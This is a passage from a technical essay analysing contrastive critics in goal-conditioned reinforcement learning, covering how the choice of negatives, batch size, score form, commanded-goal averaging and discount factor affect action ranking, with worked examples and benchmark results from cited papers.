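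The drawback is that scores for different goals no longer have any fixed relation. The loss permits adding any function of $g$ to the score, so it doesn't determine whether the score includes the marginal. The log occupancy, $\log p(g \mid x)$, minimises the loss just as well as the log ratio. An agent trained this way may score "long" higher for W than for G, or lower, depending only on how training went, so it can't use its scores to decide which of two goals is easier to reach. The method described earlier for valuing an arbitrary reward also fails, because it depends on the relative weights of many future states.

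The reversed loss also relies on drawing the wrong anchors from the same pool as the true ones. If "long" and "short" were the true anchor equally often, but "long" appeared twice as often among the wrong anchors, the scores for "long" would fall by 0.69 relative to those for "short". The  correct score for "long" is only 0.59 higher for G, so the agent would switch to "short". Standard implementations avoid this by taking all the anchors from one batch.

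Many papers add the two forms of InfoNCE. A score that minimises both can differ from the log ratio only by a term that depends on the anchor alone and can also be written as depending on the goal alone. If the data link all the anchors and goals, this term must be constant, so the score equals the log ratio plus a constant. Park and colleagues assume this form for a second score that compares two states, which they use for planning. Bortkiewicz and colleagues combine the symmetric loss with the log-sum-exp penalty. In theory, the symmetric loss does not need the penalty to rank actions correctly, although a partly trained network may still benefit from it.

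### The effect of batch size

The binary loss has no free offset, but the way the 2022 algorithm applies it introduces a known one. In a batch of $B$ anchors, each anchor meets one positive and $B-1$ negatives, and the code gives every entry of the grid the same weight. The expected loss for one pair is then

$$L(f) = -\,p(g \mid x)\,\log\sigma(f)\;-\;(B-1)\,p(g)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(f)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero as before gives $e^{f} = p(g \mid x)/[(B-1)\,p(g)]$, so

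$$f^{*}(x,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid x)}{p(g)} - \log(B-1)$$

This is the same shift that Levy and Goldberg found in word2vec, with $k = B-1$. For a batch of 256, the shift is 5.5. In the running example, the optimal scores for G become −5.9 for "short" and −5.3 for "long", which correspond to probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 per cent that G is a positive. Both probabilities are low because only one state in 256 is a positive.

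The shift is the same for every anchor and goal, so it affects neither the ranking of actions nor comparisons between goals, but it does change how to interpret an individual score. With this batch size, a goal that is exactly as likely as usual has a score of −5.5, and a score of zero means that the goal is 255 times as likely as usual. Doubling the batch to 512 lowers every optimal score by 0.69. Recovering the occupancy from the score requires multiplying $e^{f}$ by both $B-1$ and the marginal.

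InfoNCE with the log-sum-exp penalty happens to have almost the same baseline. Its scores are lower than the log ratio by about $\log B$, which is also 5.5 for a batch of 256.

### Negatives from another source

So far the negatives have come from the marginal. Suppose they come instead from some other distribution $q(g)$ that takes no account of the anchor. With one negative per positive, the derivation is unchanged except that $q(g)$ replaces $p(g)$:

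$$f^{*}(x,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid x)}{q(g)}$$

For a fixed goal, $q(g)$ is the same for every action, so it doesn't change how actions are ranked. Huang and colleagues use this to show that the value interpretation still holds for their method, which draws its negatives from a different source.

The choice of negatives does change comparisons between goals. With negatives from the marginal, W has a higher score than G after "long" (0.69 against 0.25) because W is rare in the data. With equal numbers of G, D and W as negatives, the order reverses: W has −1.20 and G has 0.99, although the agent's behaviour and the environment are the same. The table shows these scores and those for a third source of negatives, discussed below.

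| Negatives drawn from | "Short", goal G | "Long", goal G | "Long", goal W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures of all anchors | −0.34 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| G, D and W equally | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| The anchor's own, very long trajectory | 0 | −0.11 | very high |

With uniform negatives, the score is the logarithm of the occupancy plus a constant, so it can be used to compare goals. The scores of G and W differ by 2.20, the logarithm of 9, because the agent spends nine times as much discounted time at G as at W. When states are camera images, however, an image drawn uniformly at random is only noise, and a network could reject it without learning anything about where actions lead. Futures of other anchors are harder to reject because they are real states from the same environment.

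Wherever the negatives come from, they have to include every state that can occur as a positive. If they never include one such state, W, the loss keeps falling as the score for W rises, for every action that can lead there. Two actions that reach W with different probabilities would then both have an optimal score of $+\infty$, so the agent could not tell which is better. Huang and colleagues note that mixing in random states from the whole dataset always prevents this.

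### Negatives that depend on the anchor

The guarantee for ranking actions fails when the choice of negatives depends on the anchor, because the baseline is then $q(g \mid x)$, which can differ between two actions the agent is comparing.

*ViSA* (2026), a method for goal-conditioned robots, is a mild case because it takes the negatives for an anchor from runs in which the agent was pursuing other goals. Suppose a dataset has only two commanded goals, and the first goal's location accounts for 80 per cent of the futures in runs aimed at it and 10 per cent in runs aimed at the second. For that location, an action recorded on the way to the first goal has a baseline of 0.1, and an action recorded on the way to the second has a baseline of 0.8. Even if both actions lead to the first goal equally well, the first action's score is 2.1 higher. With many commanded goals, leaving one out usually changes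 the baseline little, except for a place the agent rarely visits unless told to go there.

Negatives from the anchor's own trajectory can cause a larger distortion. Suppose each negative is a state chosen uniformly from the anchor's trajectory, and trajectories are very long. After "long", the agent passes through W once and spends nearly all the remaining steps at G, so the baseline for G is 1 and the ratio is $0.9/1 = 0.9$. After "short", half the trajectories end at G and half at D, so the baseline for G is 0.5 and the ratio is $0.5/0.5 = 1$. The binary loss now gives "short" a score of 0 and "long" a score of −0.11, so the agent chooses "short", which fails half the time.

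This happens because failing to reach G halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the probability of reaching G cancels out. With this baseline, the score measures only how early G appears in the trajectories that contain it, and "short" reaches G one step sooner in those.

### Why puzzles benefit from such negatives

Despite this risk, negatives from the same trajectory help considerably on some problems. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, studied five puzzles, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares in a maze. Each recorded game has its own random layout of walls. Under ordinary contrastive training, a state and its true future share the same walls, while the negatives almost always have different ones. The network can therefore identify the positive by comparing walls, without using the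 boxes' positions.

In practice, the classifier reached almost 100 per cent accuracy very early in training. But the distances between its vectors correlated only weakly with the number of moves between states, and all the states from one game formed a tight cluster, so the vectors were of little use for deciding which box to push next.

The optimal score explains how this can happen. Suppose there are 100,000 equally common mazes, about the number of games in the Sokoban dataset. For a goal in the same maze as the anchor, the log ratio splits into two parts:

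$$\log\frac{p(g \mid x)}{p(g)} = \log\frac{p(g \mid x)}{p(g \mid \text{maze})} + \log 100{,}000$$

The second part, 11.5, is the same for every state in the maze, so all the information about the order of moves is in the first part. A perfectly trained network would learn both parts. But in a random batch of 512, only about one anchor in 200 has a negative from its own maze, so once the network has learned to match the walls, learning the order of moves reduces the loss only slightly more.

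Ziarko and colleagues call the fixed part of a state, such as the walls, its context. In the idealised version of their method, all the negatives share the anchor's context, so comparing walls doesn't help identify the positive. They show that this objective never exceeds the conditional mutual information $I(X;X_+ \mid C)$, which is the information the present state $X$ gives about the future state $X_+$ when the context $C$ is already known. If the present state determines the context, as in Sokoban, this equals $I(X;X_+) - I(X_+;C)$. Ordinary contrastive training increases the first term, and subtracting the second removes the information that comes from recognising the context.

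The practical version includes each trajectory in the batch more than once, which avoids having to identify which features are context. If every trajectory supplies two pairs, each pair has one negative example from its own trajectory and 510 from other trajectories.

Ziarko and colleagues tested the vectors with a program that always moved to the neighbouring state whose vector was closest to the solution's. The program used the rules of each puzzle to list the neighbours but did not search further ahead. Its solutions to scrambled Rubik's Cubes averaged 449 moves, compared with 1,830 for ordinary contrastive training. On the 15-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the averages were 82 and 120. The program solved every cube within the limit of 6,000 steps, but its solutions were much longer than necessary. Any cube can be solved in 26 moves, and beginners' methods need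 about 100.

The new vectors had a smaller advantage on the cube when the program searched ahead. With a budget of 6,000 positions, best-first search solved 63 per cent of the cubes using the new vectors and 54 per cent using the ordinary ones. The largest gains with search were on Sokoban and Digit Jumper, two puzzles whose layouts stay fixed throughout a game. One would expect this if the benefit comes from removing the context.

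### How many, and which ones

Including each trajectory twice improved results on every puzzle tested. Further repetition reduced performance slightly on Sokoban but substantially on several other puzzles. Using only negatives from the same trajectory also made performance worse, so the method needs negatives from other trajectories as well.

How the extra negatives enter the loss also matters. Ziarko and colleagues tried keeping the ordinary batch and adding a random state, the first state, or the last state from each anchor's trajectory as one more negative. For the cube, where every trajectory ends in the solved state, they replaced the last state with one farther from the solution. None of these variants worked on Sokoban. On cubes scrambled with 10 moves, they matched the repeated-trajectory method, but only after the researchers rescaled the added negatives' scores, and they fell behind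 at 15 and 20 moves.

The proposed explanation is that training pushes the vector of a state used only as a negative away from the anchor, and no other pair pulls it back. When a trajectory appears twice, each negative from it is also the positive of another anchor. In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues combined their loss with *C-Learning* and found that reusing goals as negatives without also using them as positives hurt performance. They suspected a similar problem, an imbalance in the gradients. Neither group tested the explanation directly.

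The reversed InfoNCE loss did better than the symmetric form on the cube and the 15-puzzle, and slightly better on the other puzzles. On the cube, combining the symmetric form with negatives from the same trajectory lowered the success rate.

### What the puzzle score measures

In Sokoban, the new baseline is approximately how common a state is within its own maze. The score no longer includes the 11.5 for matching the walls, and it compares how likely a state is to come next with how likely it is at any point in the game. All the player's available moves lead to states in the same maze, so a baseline that depends only on the maze and the goal is the same for every move and does not affect their ranking. The idealised method has exactly this property. In the running example, the method would change nothing, because both actions start from the same place and no fixed feature separates them.

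The practical method only approximates this, because it draws negatives from one trajectory rather than from everything that could happen in the maze. The approximation is good if the action being judged has little influence on which states the trajectory contains. It is poor in the running example, where "short" determines whether the trajectory can end at D. Ziarko and colleagues trained on Sokoban games that all ended in success, so their data contain no equivalent of D. Without search, their program solved few levels. They attribute this to dead ends, where one wrong push makes a level unsolvable.

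The Rubik's Cube has no fixed context, since any position can lead to any other, but Ziarko and colleagues suggest that it has a slowly changing one. A single move leaves much of the cube as it was, and in the more scrambled part of a trajectory, counting matching squares distinguishes true pairs from false ones 90 per cent of the time. Negatives from the same trajectory make this shortcut less reliable. Here the theory no longer guarantees the ranking of moves, and the support for the method comes from the experimental results.

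The same change helped on recordings of a simulated robot hand. The rank correlation between a state's distance to the end of its trajectory, as measured by the vectors, and its actual position in time rose from 0.5–0.8 to above 0.9. Ziarko and colleagues found this surprising, and suggest that the hand's starting position, which varies between recordings, acts as a context. A high correlation shows that the vectors order the states within one trajectory correctly, but not that they would rank actions correctly when some lead to failure, because that requires comparing different trajectories.

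### Scores with a limited range

The form of the score is the remaining influence on the baseline. When a method scales both vectors to length 1, their inner product becomes a cosine, which can represent only a limited range of ratios. Adding a constant to all of an anchor's scores does not change the InfoNCE loss, so only the differences between scores matter. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the largest ratio they can represent is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest.

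A cosine score can only range from −1 to 1, which limits the ratios it can represent. For "long", the true ratio is 2 for W and 0 for D, but a score that represents W's ratio correctly can't represent a ratio below 0.27 for D. In a batch of 256, even a network that gives the positive a cosine of 1 and every negative a cosine of −1 assigns the positive a probability of only 2.8 per cent. An unrestricted inner product can get as close to 100 per cent as the data allow.

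Limiting scores to cosines affects the binary loss more, because this loss also determines the scores' absolute level. With 255 negatives per positive, the optimal score is above −1 only if the goal is at least 94 times as likely as usual after the action. For all other pairs, the best available cosine is −1, so their scores can't distinguish a good action from a bad one.

The usual remedy is to divide the cosine by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the loss. At temperature $\tau$ the largest ratio can be $e^{2/\tau}$ times the smallest, so a temperature of 0.1 allows a factor of nearly 500 million. Mohamed and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1 and learn the temperature during training. Park and colleagues use unit vectors with no temperature, and derive their planning method by assuming that the inner products equal the log ratio up to a constant. Taken literally,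 this assumption requires that no ratio be more than 7.4 times another.

In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' tests, cosines did clearly worse than inner products or distances. The log-sum-exp penalty may have contributed. It pushes the log-sum-exp towards zero, but the log-sum-exp of 256 cosines at temperature 1 cannot fall below 4.5, so the penalty keeps pushing every cosine towards −1, including those of positive pairs.

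## Whose behaviour the score describes

The negatives set the baseline of the score. The positives come from recorded trajectories, so the numerator, $p(g \mid s,a)$, depends on both the action and what the agent did afterwards. A high score means that the goal tends to follow if the data-collecting policy continues after the action.

### One score for many commanded goals

A replay buffer usually holds episodes with many different commanded goals. The critic receives a state, an action and a candidate future state, but not the commanded goal of the episode they came from. It therefore learns an average over commanded goals $c$:

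$$p(g \mid s,a) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid s,a)\; p_c(g \mid s,a)$$

Here $P(c \mid s,a)$ is the share of recordings of this state and action that come from episodes commanded to reach $c$, and $p_c(g \mid s,a)$ is the occupancy of $g$ when the agent keeps pursuing $c$. An agent trying to reach $g$ needs $p_g(g \mid s,a)$, the occupancy of $g$ when it keeps pursuing $g$. Eysenbach and colleagues note directly after Lemma 4.1 that the Q-function in the lemma belongs to the average of the goal-conditioned policies.

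They describe this average as a single policy that picks actions at each state in the proportions found in the data. That description gives the right overall frequency of visits to each state, but it can be wrong for a particular anchor, because an episode keeps its commanded goal from start to finish. Suppose episodes use two doors equally often, and both doors lead straight to the same waypoint, where the agent turns towards G or D. The goal is G in 90 per cent of the episodes that use the first door and D in 90 per cent of those that use the second. If the agent always turns the right way and $\gamma = 0.9$, the occupancy of G is 0.81 after the first door and 0.09 after the second. The average policy turns each way half the time, which would give 0.45 for both.

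The two doors have the same effect, but their scores for G differ by 2.2. An agent heading for G would choose the first door even if it were considerably worse, just because earlier agents heading for G had used it.

### Perfect data, wrong choice

One change to the running example shows how this can mislead an agent. At W, the agent can now choose to go to G or D. It was commanded to reach G in half the recorded visits to W and D in the other half, and it always went to the commanded goal. "Short" still leads to G or D with equal probability.

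| | "Short" | "Long", all recordings | "Long", when pursuing G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of G | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Occupancy of D | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Occupancy of W | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An agent trying to reach G should take "long", which is worth 0.9 to it. But the critic learns the middle column, where "long" has an occupancy of 0.45, less than the 0.5 for "short". The optimal score for "long" is therefore lower by $\log(0.5/0.45)$, or about 0.11, whatever the baseline. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action will choose "short" and miss G half the time. No recorded agent made a mistake at W. A larger network or more data of the same kind would only estimate the 0.45 more precisely.

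### Another round of data collection

Collecting more data does not necessarily correct the error. "Short" is now the top-scoring action for both goals, so the agent reaches its goal half the time, whereas it always did with "long". It still chooses perfectly at W, because only one action there leads to each goal. Suppose it sometimes tries "long" at random, equally often for each goal. Half of these visits to W end at G and half at D, so the new recordings again give "long" an occupancy of 0.45. If the agent does not explore, it collects no new recordings of "long".

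The result is different if one goal is more common. Let $q$ be the share of visits to W that come from episodes pursuing G. "Long" has the higher score for G if $0.9q > 0.5$, or $q > 0.56$. If $q$ starts at 0.6, the agent takes "long" for G and "short" for D. Nearly all later visits to W then come from episodes pursuing G, so the occupancy of G after "long" rises towards its correct value of 0.9. But the occupancy of D after "long" falls towards zero, and the agent keeps taking "short" for D. No value of $q$ gives the right choice for both goals, because the two occupancies after "long" add up to 0.9 and each would have to exceed 0.5.

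Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, found a similar pattern in agents that learn by imitation, copying the actions that preceded a goal in their recordings. This amounts to weighting each action by the same average Q-function. In a small grid world with two goals, one commanded nine times as often as the other, the agent learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, even though the researchers computed every update exactly. They also proved that in some environments each round of imitation makes the agent worse at reaching a goal.

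On ordinary benchmark tasks, however, correcting for the averaging improved the imitation agents' results by a median of only 3 per cent. The improvement was 62 per cent when the researchers skewed the distribution of goals. Averaging does little harm if different goals require similar actions, or if the routes to them pass through different states. The problem arises where routes share a state and then separate, as they do at W.

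### A filter and its guarantee

The 2022 contrastive paper includes a proof that training improves the policy, but only with an extra filtering step. For each training pair, let $\tau$ be the recorded stretch of states and actions from the anchor to the future state $g$, and let $c$ be the commanded goal of the episode. The filter discards the pair if

$$\left|\frac{\pi(\tau \mid c)}{\pi(\tau \mid g)} - 1\right| > \epsilon$$

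The idea is to keep a recording only if the agent would have behaved in almost the same way when commanded to reach the state it did reach. Lemma 4.2 then states that, with finitely many states and actions and a perfectly trained critic, one round of training lowers the expected return for any commanded goal by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound has the same form as the one given earlier for errors in the estimated Q, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.005. That requires a very strict filter, because over the average stretch of 100 steps, the two policies' action probabilities can differ by only about 0.005 per cent at each step if the differences all go in the same direction.

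In the running example, the filter does not remove the mixing, however small $\epsilon$ is. When an episode commanded to reach D passes through W and arrives at D, the commanded and reached goals are the same, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the filter keeps the pair. It also keeps pairs from episodes that are commanded to reach G and do so. If the agent tries "short" equally often for both goals, the filter keeps all the pairs after "short" too.

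The filter may remove some pairs whose future state is W, depending on how the agent behaves when W is its commanded goal. If it removes all of them, "long" has half its remaining futures at G and half at D, so it ties with "short". If any remain, "short" still has the higher score. The lemma implies that the agent loses almost nothing when $\epsilon$ is close to zero, but an agent that switches from "long" to "short" drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

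The gap is in a step the proof borrows from the imitation paper. That step requires the Q-values for a goal to be almost the same whichever goal the agent is pursuing, and it derives this from trajectories being about equally likely under any two commands. In the example, the value of "long" for reaching G is 0.9 when the agent pursues G and 0 when it pursues D. The filter cannot detect this difference because it compares only the commanded goal with the goal reached. Estimating the score for G correctly would require discarding all episodes commanded to reach D, including the successful ones, but those episodes would be needed to estimate the score for D. Each goal would need its own dataset, so the algorithm could no longer use one batch to train the scores for all goals.

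The filter also has little experimental support. Eysenbach and colleagues report that it can reduce the performance of contrastive training. In the imitation paper, it did no harm on the one navigation task where it was tested. Both papers leave the filter out of their main experiments, so the convergence guarantee does not cover the algorithm that people use.

### Replacing the recorded future

Temporal-difference learning offers a more direct solution. It trains the estimate at one state on the estimate at the next, using the fact that the occupancy splits into the next step and everything after it:

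$$p(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(s_1 = g \mid s,a) + \gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'}\big[p(g \mid s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the recorded next state, but $a'$ is the action the current policy would choose in $s'$ when commanded to reach $g$. Only one step comes from the recording, so the goal the agent was pursuing at the time no longer matters.

In the example, an agent at W that wants to reach G chooses the action that leads there, and the occupancy of G after that action is 1. "Long" never leads to G on the first step, so the occupancy of G after it is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. A recording of "long" from an episode that ended at D is as useful for this calculation as one from an episode that ended at G, since both show that "long" leads to W. The result for "short" is still 0.5, so the agent now correctly chooses "long". The same calculation gives 0.9 for "long" when the goal is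 D.

*C-Learning*, the predecessor of the 2022 algorithm, builds this recursion into the binary loss. For each anchor, it treats the next state as a positive with weight $1-\gamma$, and a random goal $g$ as both a negative with weight 1 and a positive with weight $\gamma e^{f(s',a',g)}$. The exponential is the network's current estimate of how much more common $g$ is after the next step than in general. At the optimum, the score is the log ratio for the policy that pursues $g$, rather than for the average policy.

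Contrastive difference predictive coding, the method of Zheng and colleagues, does the same for InfoNCE. It splits the loss into a term for the next state, with weight $1-\gamma$, and a term for later states, with weight $\gamma$. The second term would normally require samples from the future of the current policy. Zheng and colleagues use random states from the data instead and give each one the weight

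$$w(s',a',g_1) = \frac{e^{f(s',a',g_1)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(s',a',g_j)}}$$

Dividing by the average removes InfoNCE's free offset. This doubled the median success rate compared with earlier methods. In small environments with a finite number of states, it needed up to 1,500 times less data than InfoNCE trained on recorded futures.

Temporal-difference learning evaluates the current policy, which may not be a good one. If the agent often takes the wrong turn at W, the recursion correctly gives "long" a low value. The training target also depends on the network's own estimates, so an error at W affects the estimate at S.

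In the 2022 experiments, *C-Learning* did better than the simpler contrastive method on three tasks and worse on others. Adding the two losses gave results consistently among the best. At its optimum, the combined loss estimates the average of the two occupancies. For G after "long", that is $(0.9 + 0.45)/2 = 0.675$, which is still too low but high enough to rank "long" above "short".

### Combining pieces of different trajectories

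The recursion should also let an agent find routes that no recording contains. Suppose some recordings run from A through W to D, and others run from B through W to G. G never follows A in the data, so if the critic learns from recorded futures, the optimal score for reaching G from A is $-\infty$. Temporal-difference learning can pass the value of G back from W to A. Researchers call this ability stitching and have often assumed that it requires temporal-difference learning.

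*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) tested this assumption in a grid world where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target positions. In the first setting, the agent had to move the boxes from one quarter of the board to a neighbouring quarter in each training task, and to the diagonally opposite quarter in the test. The agent could solve the test by combining two moves of the kind it had practised.

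With one box, a temporal-difference method called a deep Q-network was almost perfect on both the training tasks and the test. Contrastive training and a version of *C-Learning* that used recorded futures did much worse on the test than in training, as the theory predicts. But the deep Q-network also got worse as the number of boxes increased, and with four boxes it never succeeded on the test. Agents often moved one box diagonally too early, which produced an arrangement they had not seen in training, with boxes in three different quarters. The recursion needs accurate estimates to combine, and the network had no experience with these arrangements.

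The second setting avoided unfamiliar arrangements. During training, some boxes were already on their targets, and at test time the agent had to move all of them. Contrastive training has no explicit way of combining trajectories, but it did well here, even when training had required the agent to move only three of the four boxes. Exact optimisation would give little or no value to goals that rarely or never follow a state in the data, so this success must come from how the network generalises. Two states that differ only in the position of one box probably have similar vectors, and a score learned for one carries over to the other.

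Increasing the size of the critic made more difference than switching to temporal-difference learning. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues replaced a network with two layers of 256 units with a deeper one with 1,024 units per layer, the gap between training and test performance narrowed for both types of method. These experiments used a simple grid with six possible actions, and the agents chose actions directly from the critic's scores. It is uncertain how far the results extend to robots, where a separate policy network also has to generalise.

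### Conditioning on several actions

The critic can also take more of the future as an input, so that it averages over less. In the running example, a critic that receives two actions would give G an occupancy of 0.9 after "long, then turn to G" and 0 after "long, then turn to D", regardless of how often the recorded agents turned each way.

Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, apply this idea by giving the critic several consecutive actions and training the policy to output the same number. Sequences of three actions raised average success by about 30 per cent on 18 sets of recorded robot-manipulation data. When agents collected their own data on 11 walking and navigation tasks, success rose by 93 per cent.

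These gains may not come from relying less on the data-collecting policy. Korniak and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 for the recorded data, so states after the third step still account for 86 per cent of the occupancy. They propose instead that a sequence of actions contains more information about the goal. To test this, they measured how often the critic picked out an anchor's true future from a batch. Adding one action to the state improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 improved it by about 9.5.

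Some of this information may be about intentions. In the example with two doors, the choice of door helps predict where the agent will end up only because it reveals the commanded goal. Several actions in a row would usually reveal more. Better prediction of this kind does not necessarily help an agent choose actions.

In a second test, Korniak and colleagues trained a single-action critic to imitate the scores of the multi-action critic. An agent using this critic still outperformed one trained with ordinary contrastive learning on three datasets, by roughly 30 to 100 per cent. They conclude that the multi-action critic learned better representations. But they trained the single-action critic with expectile regression, which can favour high values over the average. If it did so here, the critic would have given each action the value of its better continuations, which also reduces the dependence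 on average later behaviour. The experiment does not show whether the improvement came from this effect or from better representations.

Longer action sequences make the policy harder to train. On one task where a robot arm moves a cube, success peaked at about 72 per cent with five actions and fell almost to zero with 30, although the critic's predictions were most accurate with 30. Korniak and colleagues brought success back up to about 50 per cent by training a five-action critic to imitate the 30-action critic. The 30-action critic therefore contained useful information that the policy had not used.

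### Causes missing from the recordings

Temporal-difference learning removes the effect of the commanded goal because the goal influences which actions an agent takes but not where those actions lead. It does not help when something unrecorded influences both the action and its result, as the wind does in the lava corridor of Huang and colleagues. The expert there moves forward only when the wind is safe, so even the one-step recordings are misleading.

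Huang and colleagues distinguish two transition probabilities. The observational probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is how often $s'$ followed when the demonstrator chose $a$. The interventional probability $P_a(s' \mid s)$ is how often $s'$ would follow if an agent took $a$ regardless of the circumstances. A critic trained on recordings learns from the observational probability, but an agent that cannot observe the wind needs the interventional one. The two are related by

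$$P_a(s' \mid s) = \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s)\; T(s,a,a',s')$$

where $T(s,a,a',s')$ is the probability that $a$ would have led to $s'$ on the occasions when the demonstrator in fact chose $a'$. When $a' = a$, this is the observational probability. For other actions, the recordings do not determine it.

Suppose the wind is safe 70 per cent of the time, and the expert waits whenever it is not. Every recorded move forward then succeeds, but the recordings do not show whether moving forward would have been fatal or harmless when the expert waited. We can conclude only that moving forward regardless of the wind succeeds between 70 and 100 per cent of the time, and more recordings of the same expert would not narrow this range.

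The correction proposed by Huang and colleagues is to assume the worst outcome that fits the recordings. They prove that the resulting occupancy is never higher than the true one. In practice, they approximate it in three steps:

1. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state, the agent's action and the demonstrator's action. When the two actions are the same, it learns to reproduce the recorded result. When they differ, it learns to predict states from a second set of recordings, in which a non-expert often ends up in places such as the lava. A smoothness constraint keeps the predictions close to the recorded results when the two actions are similar.
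2. They simulate the agent's current policy in this model, drawing a new demonstrator's action at each step from a model of the expert's behaviour.
3. They use the simulated future states as positives and train the critic with the usual binary loss.

The simulation follows the agent's own policy, so the critic also stops averaging over the demonstrator's later choices. Its scores describe the agent's behaviour in a pessimistic model of the world. The lower-bound guarantee applies to the exact worst case, which the trained model only approximates.

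Huang and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, each with a risky short route and a safe long one. The table gives success rates in per cent, including those for a goal-conditioned form of implicit Q-learning, a temporal-difference method.

| Task | Contrastive | Implicit Q-learning | Pessimistic contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with wind and lava | 51 | 51 | 92 |
| Point maze with a swamp | 35 | 35 | 100 |
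| Four-legged robot with falling rocks | 63 | 62 | 82 |

In the corridor, the pessimistic agent took the safe route in every test, although that route takes about 39 steps instead of 13. The results in the point maze match a simple calculation. The shortcut crosses three swamp cells, each of which traps the agent with probability 0.3, so an agent that ignores the danger gets through with probability $0.7^3$, or 34 per cent. Both standard methods took the shortcut every time.

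The third comparison is less direct because the pessimistic method had additional data. Huang and colleagues sometimes forced the robot to cross when the demonstrator would have waited, and used the resulting collisions to train the model. Such trials provide some of the information that demonstrations leave out, but someone has to be willing to run them. Pessimism can also cause unnecessary detours, because if an expert paused for some harmless reason, the method might treat moving forward at that point as risky.

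### Results on recorded data

If the score describes the data-collecting policy, the quality of the recordings should matter most when the agent cannot collect new data. In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues got good early results in this setting with contrastive training on AntMaze, a set of recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. They added a term to the actor step to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and took the lowest score from several critics to avoid overestimates.

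With five critics, the contrastive agent succeeded on 49 and 54 per cent of attempts on the two datasets from the largest maze. Implicit Q-learning reached 40 and 48 per cent, and goal-conditioned imitation 32 and 37 per cent. Implicit Q-learning beat the contrastive agent only on the simplest dataset, by 88 to 80 per cent. Comparing these two methods doesn't isolate the effect of temporal-difference learning, because the contrastive agent learned from relabelled goals and implicit Q-learning did not.

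OGBench, a newer benchmark, includes datasets that vary in quality. Korniak and colleagues report results for three types: clean demonstrations ("play"), demonstrations with noise added to the actions ("noisy"), and exploratory movement ("explore"). The table shows average success rates in per cent. HIQL is a method that learns to choose intermediate goals on the way to a distant one.

| Task and data | Contrastive | Contrastive, three actions | Implicit Q-learning | HIQL | Imitation |
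|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cubes, play | 29 | 28 | 28 | 6 | 2 |
| Moving cubes, noisy | 24 | 26 | 31 | 11 | 2 |
| Button puzzles, play | 29 | 28 | 37 | 7 | 0 |
| Button puzzles, noisy | 9 | 34 | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| Mixed objects, play | 33 | 54 | 51 | 38 | 5 |
| Mixed objects, noisy | 17 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes, explore | 8 | 9 | 7 | 25 | 1 |

The agents in the two contrastive columns have an advantage because Korniak and colleagues trained them with a newer type of policy and tuned one of its settings for each dataset. They copied the other results from the original benchmark paper.

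Noise had the largest effect on the button puzzles, where the success rate of ordinary contrastive training fell from 29 to 9 per cent while that of implicit Q-learning stayed about the same. On the puzzle with a four-by-four grid of buttons, ordinary contrastive training fell from 58 to 1 per cent, but the version with three actions fell only from 62 to 42. These results are roughly what one would expect if noisy later behaviour lowers the value of good first actions. The other tasks fit this explanation less well. Noise made little difference to contrastive training on the cubes, and it halved the success rate of implicit Q-learning on the mixed objects.

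Korniak and colleagues also varied the noise directly on the one-cube task and found that using several actions helped more as the noise increased. The critic's extra prediction accuracy stayed about the same, so their account based on information about the goal does not explain why the benefit grew with noise.

On the exploratory maze data, contrastive training succeeded 8 per cent of the time, far below its results on the 2022 mazes, although the benchmarks differ in other ways besides the quality of their recordings. An agent that wanders rarely goes directly from one place to another, so its recorded futures contain little information about which first action begins a good route. Temporal-difference learning alone did not solve this problem, since implicit Q-learning succeeded only 7 per cent of the time. HIQL, which breaks a long route into shorter ones, reached 25 per cent.

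## The discount factor and episodes that end early

The best action can depend on the discount factor, even when the recordings and the goal are the same. In the original running example, where W always leads to G, "short" reaches G in one step half the time and "long" reaches it in two steps every time. The occupancy of G is 0.5 for "short" and $\gamma$ for "long", because "long" misses only the first step, which has weight $1-\gamma$. So "long" is better if the discount factor is above 0.5, and "short" is better if it is below.

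More generally, suppose an action gets the agent to the goal at step $T$ with probability $p$, and the agent then stays there. The occupancy is $p\,\gamma^{T-1}$, so the discount factor sets the trade-off between arriving soon and arriving reliably. Arriving one step later reduces the occupancy as much as multiplying the probability of success by $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Mean look-ahead, $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Delay that costs as much as halving the chance of success |
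|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 step |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps |

In the lava corridor described earlier, the safe route takes about 39 steps and the risky one 13. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra 26 steps multiply the value by 0.77, so the safe route is better if the risky one fails more than 23 per cent of the time. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the safe route is better only if the risky one fails more than 74 per cent of the time. The occupancy gives no extra penalty for dying in the lava, because an agent that dies there and one that stands still for ever both spend no time at the goal and get zero.

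Without a reward function, a designer cannot specify how bad a failure is separately from how much a delay matters, because $\gamma$ determines both.

### Arriving and staying

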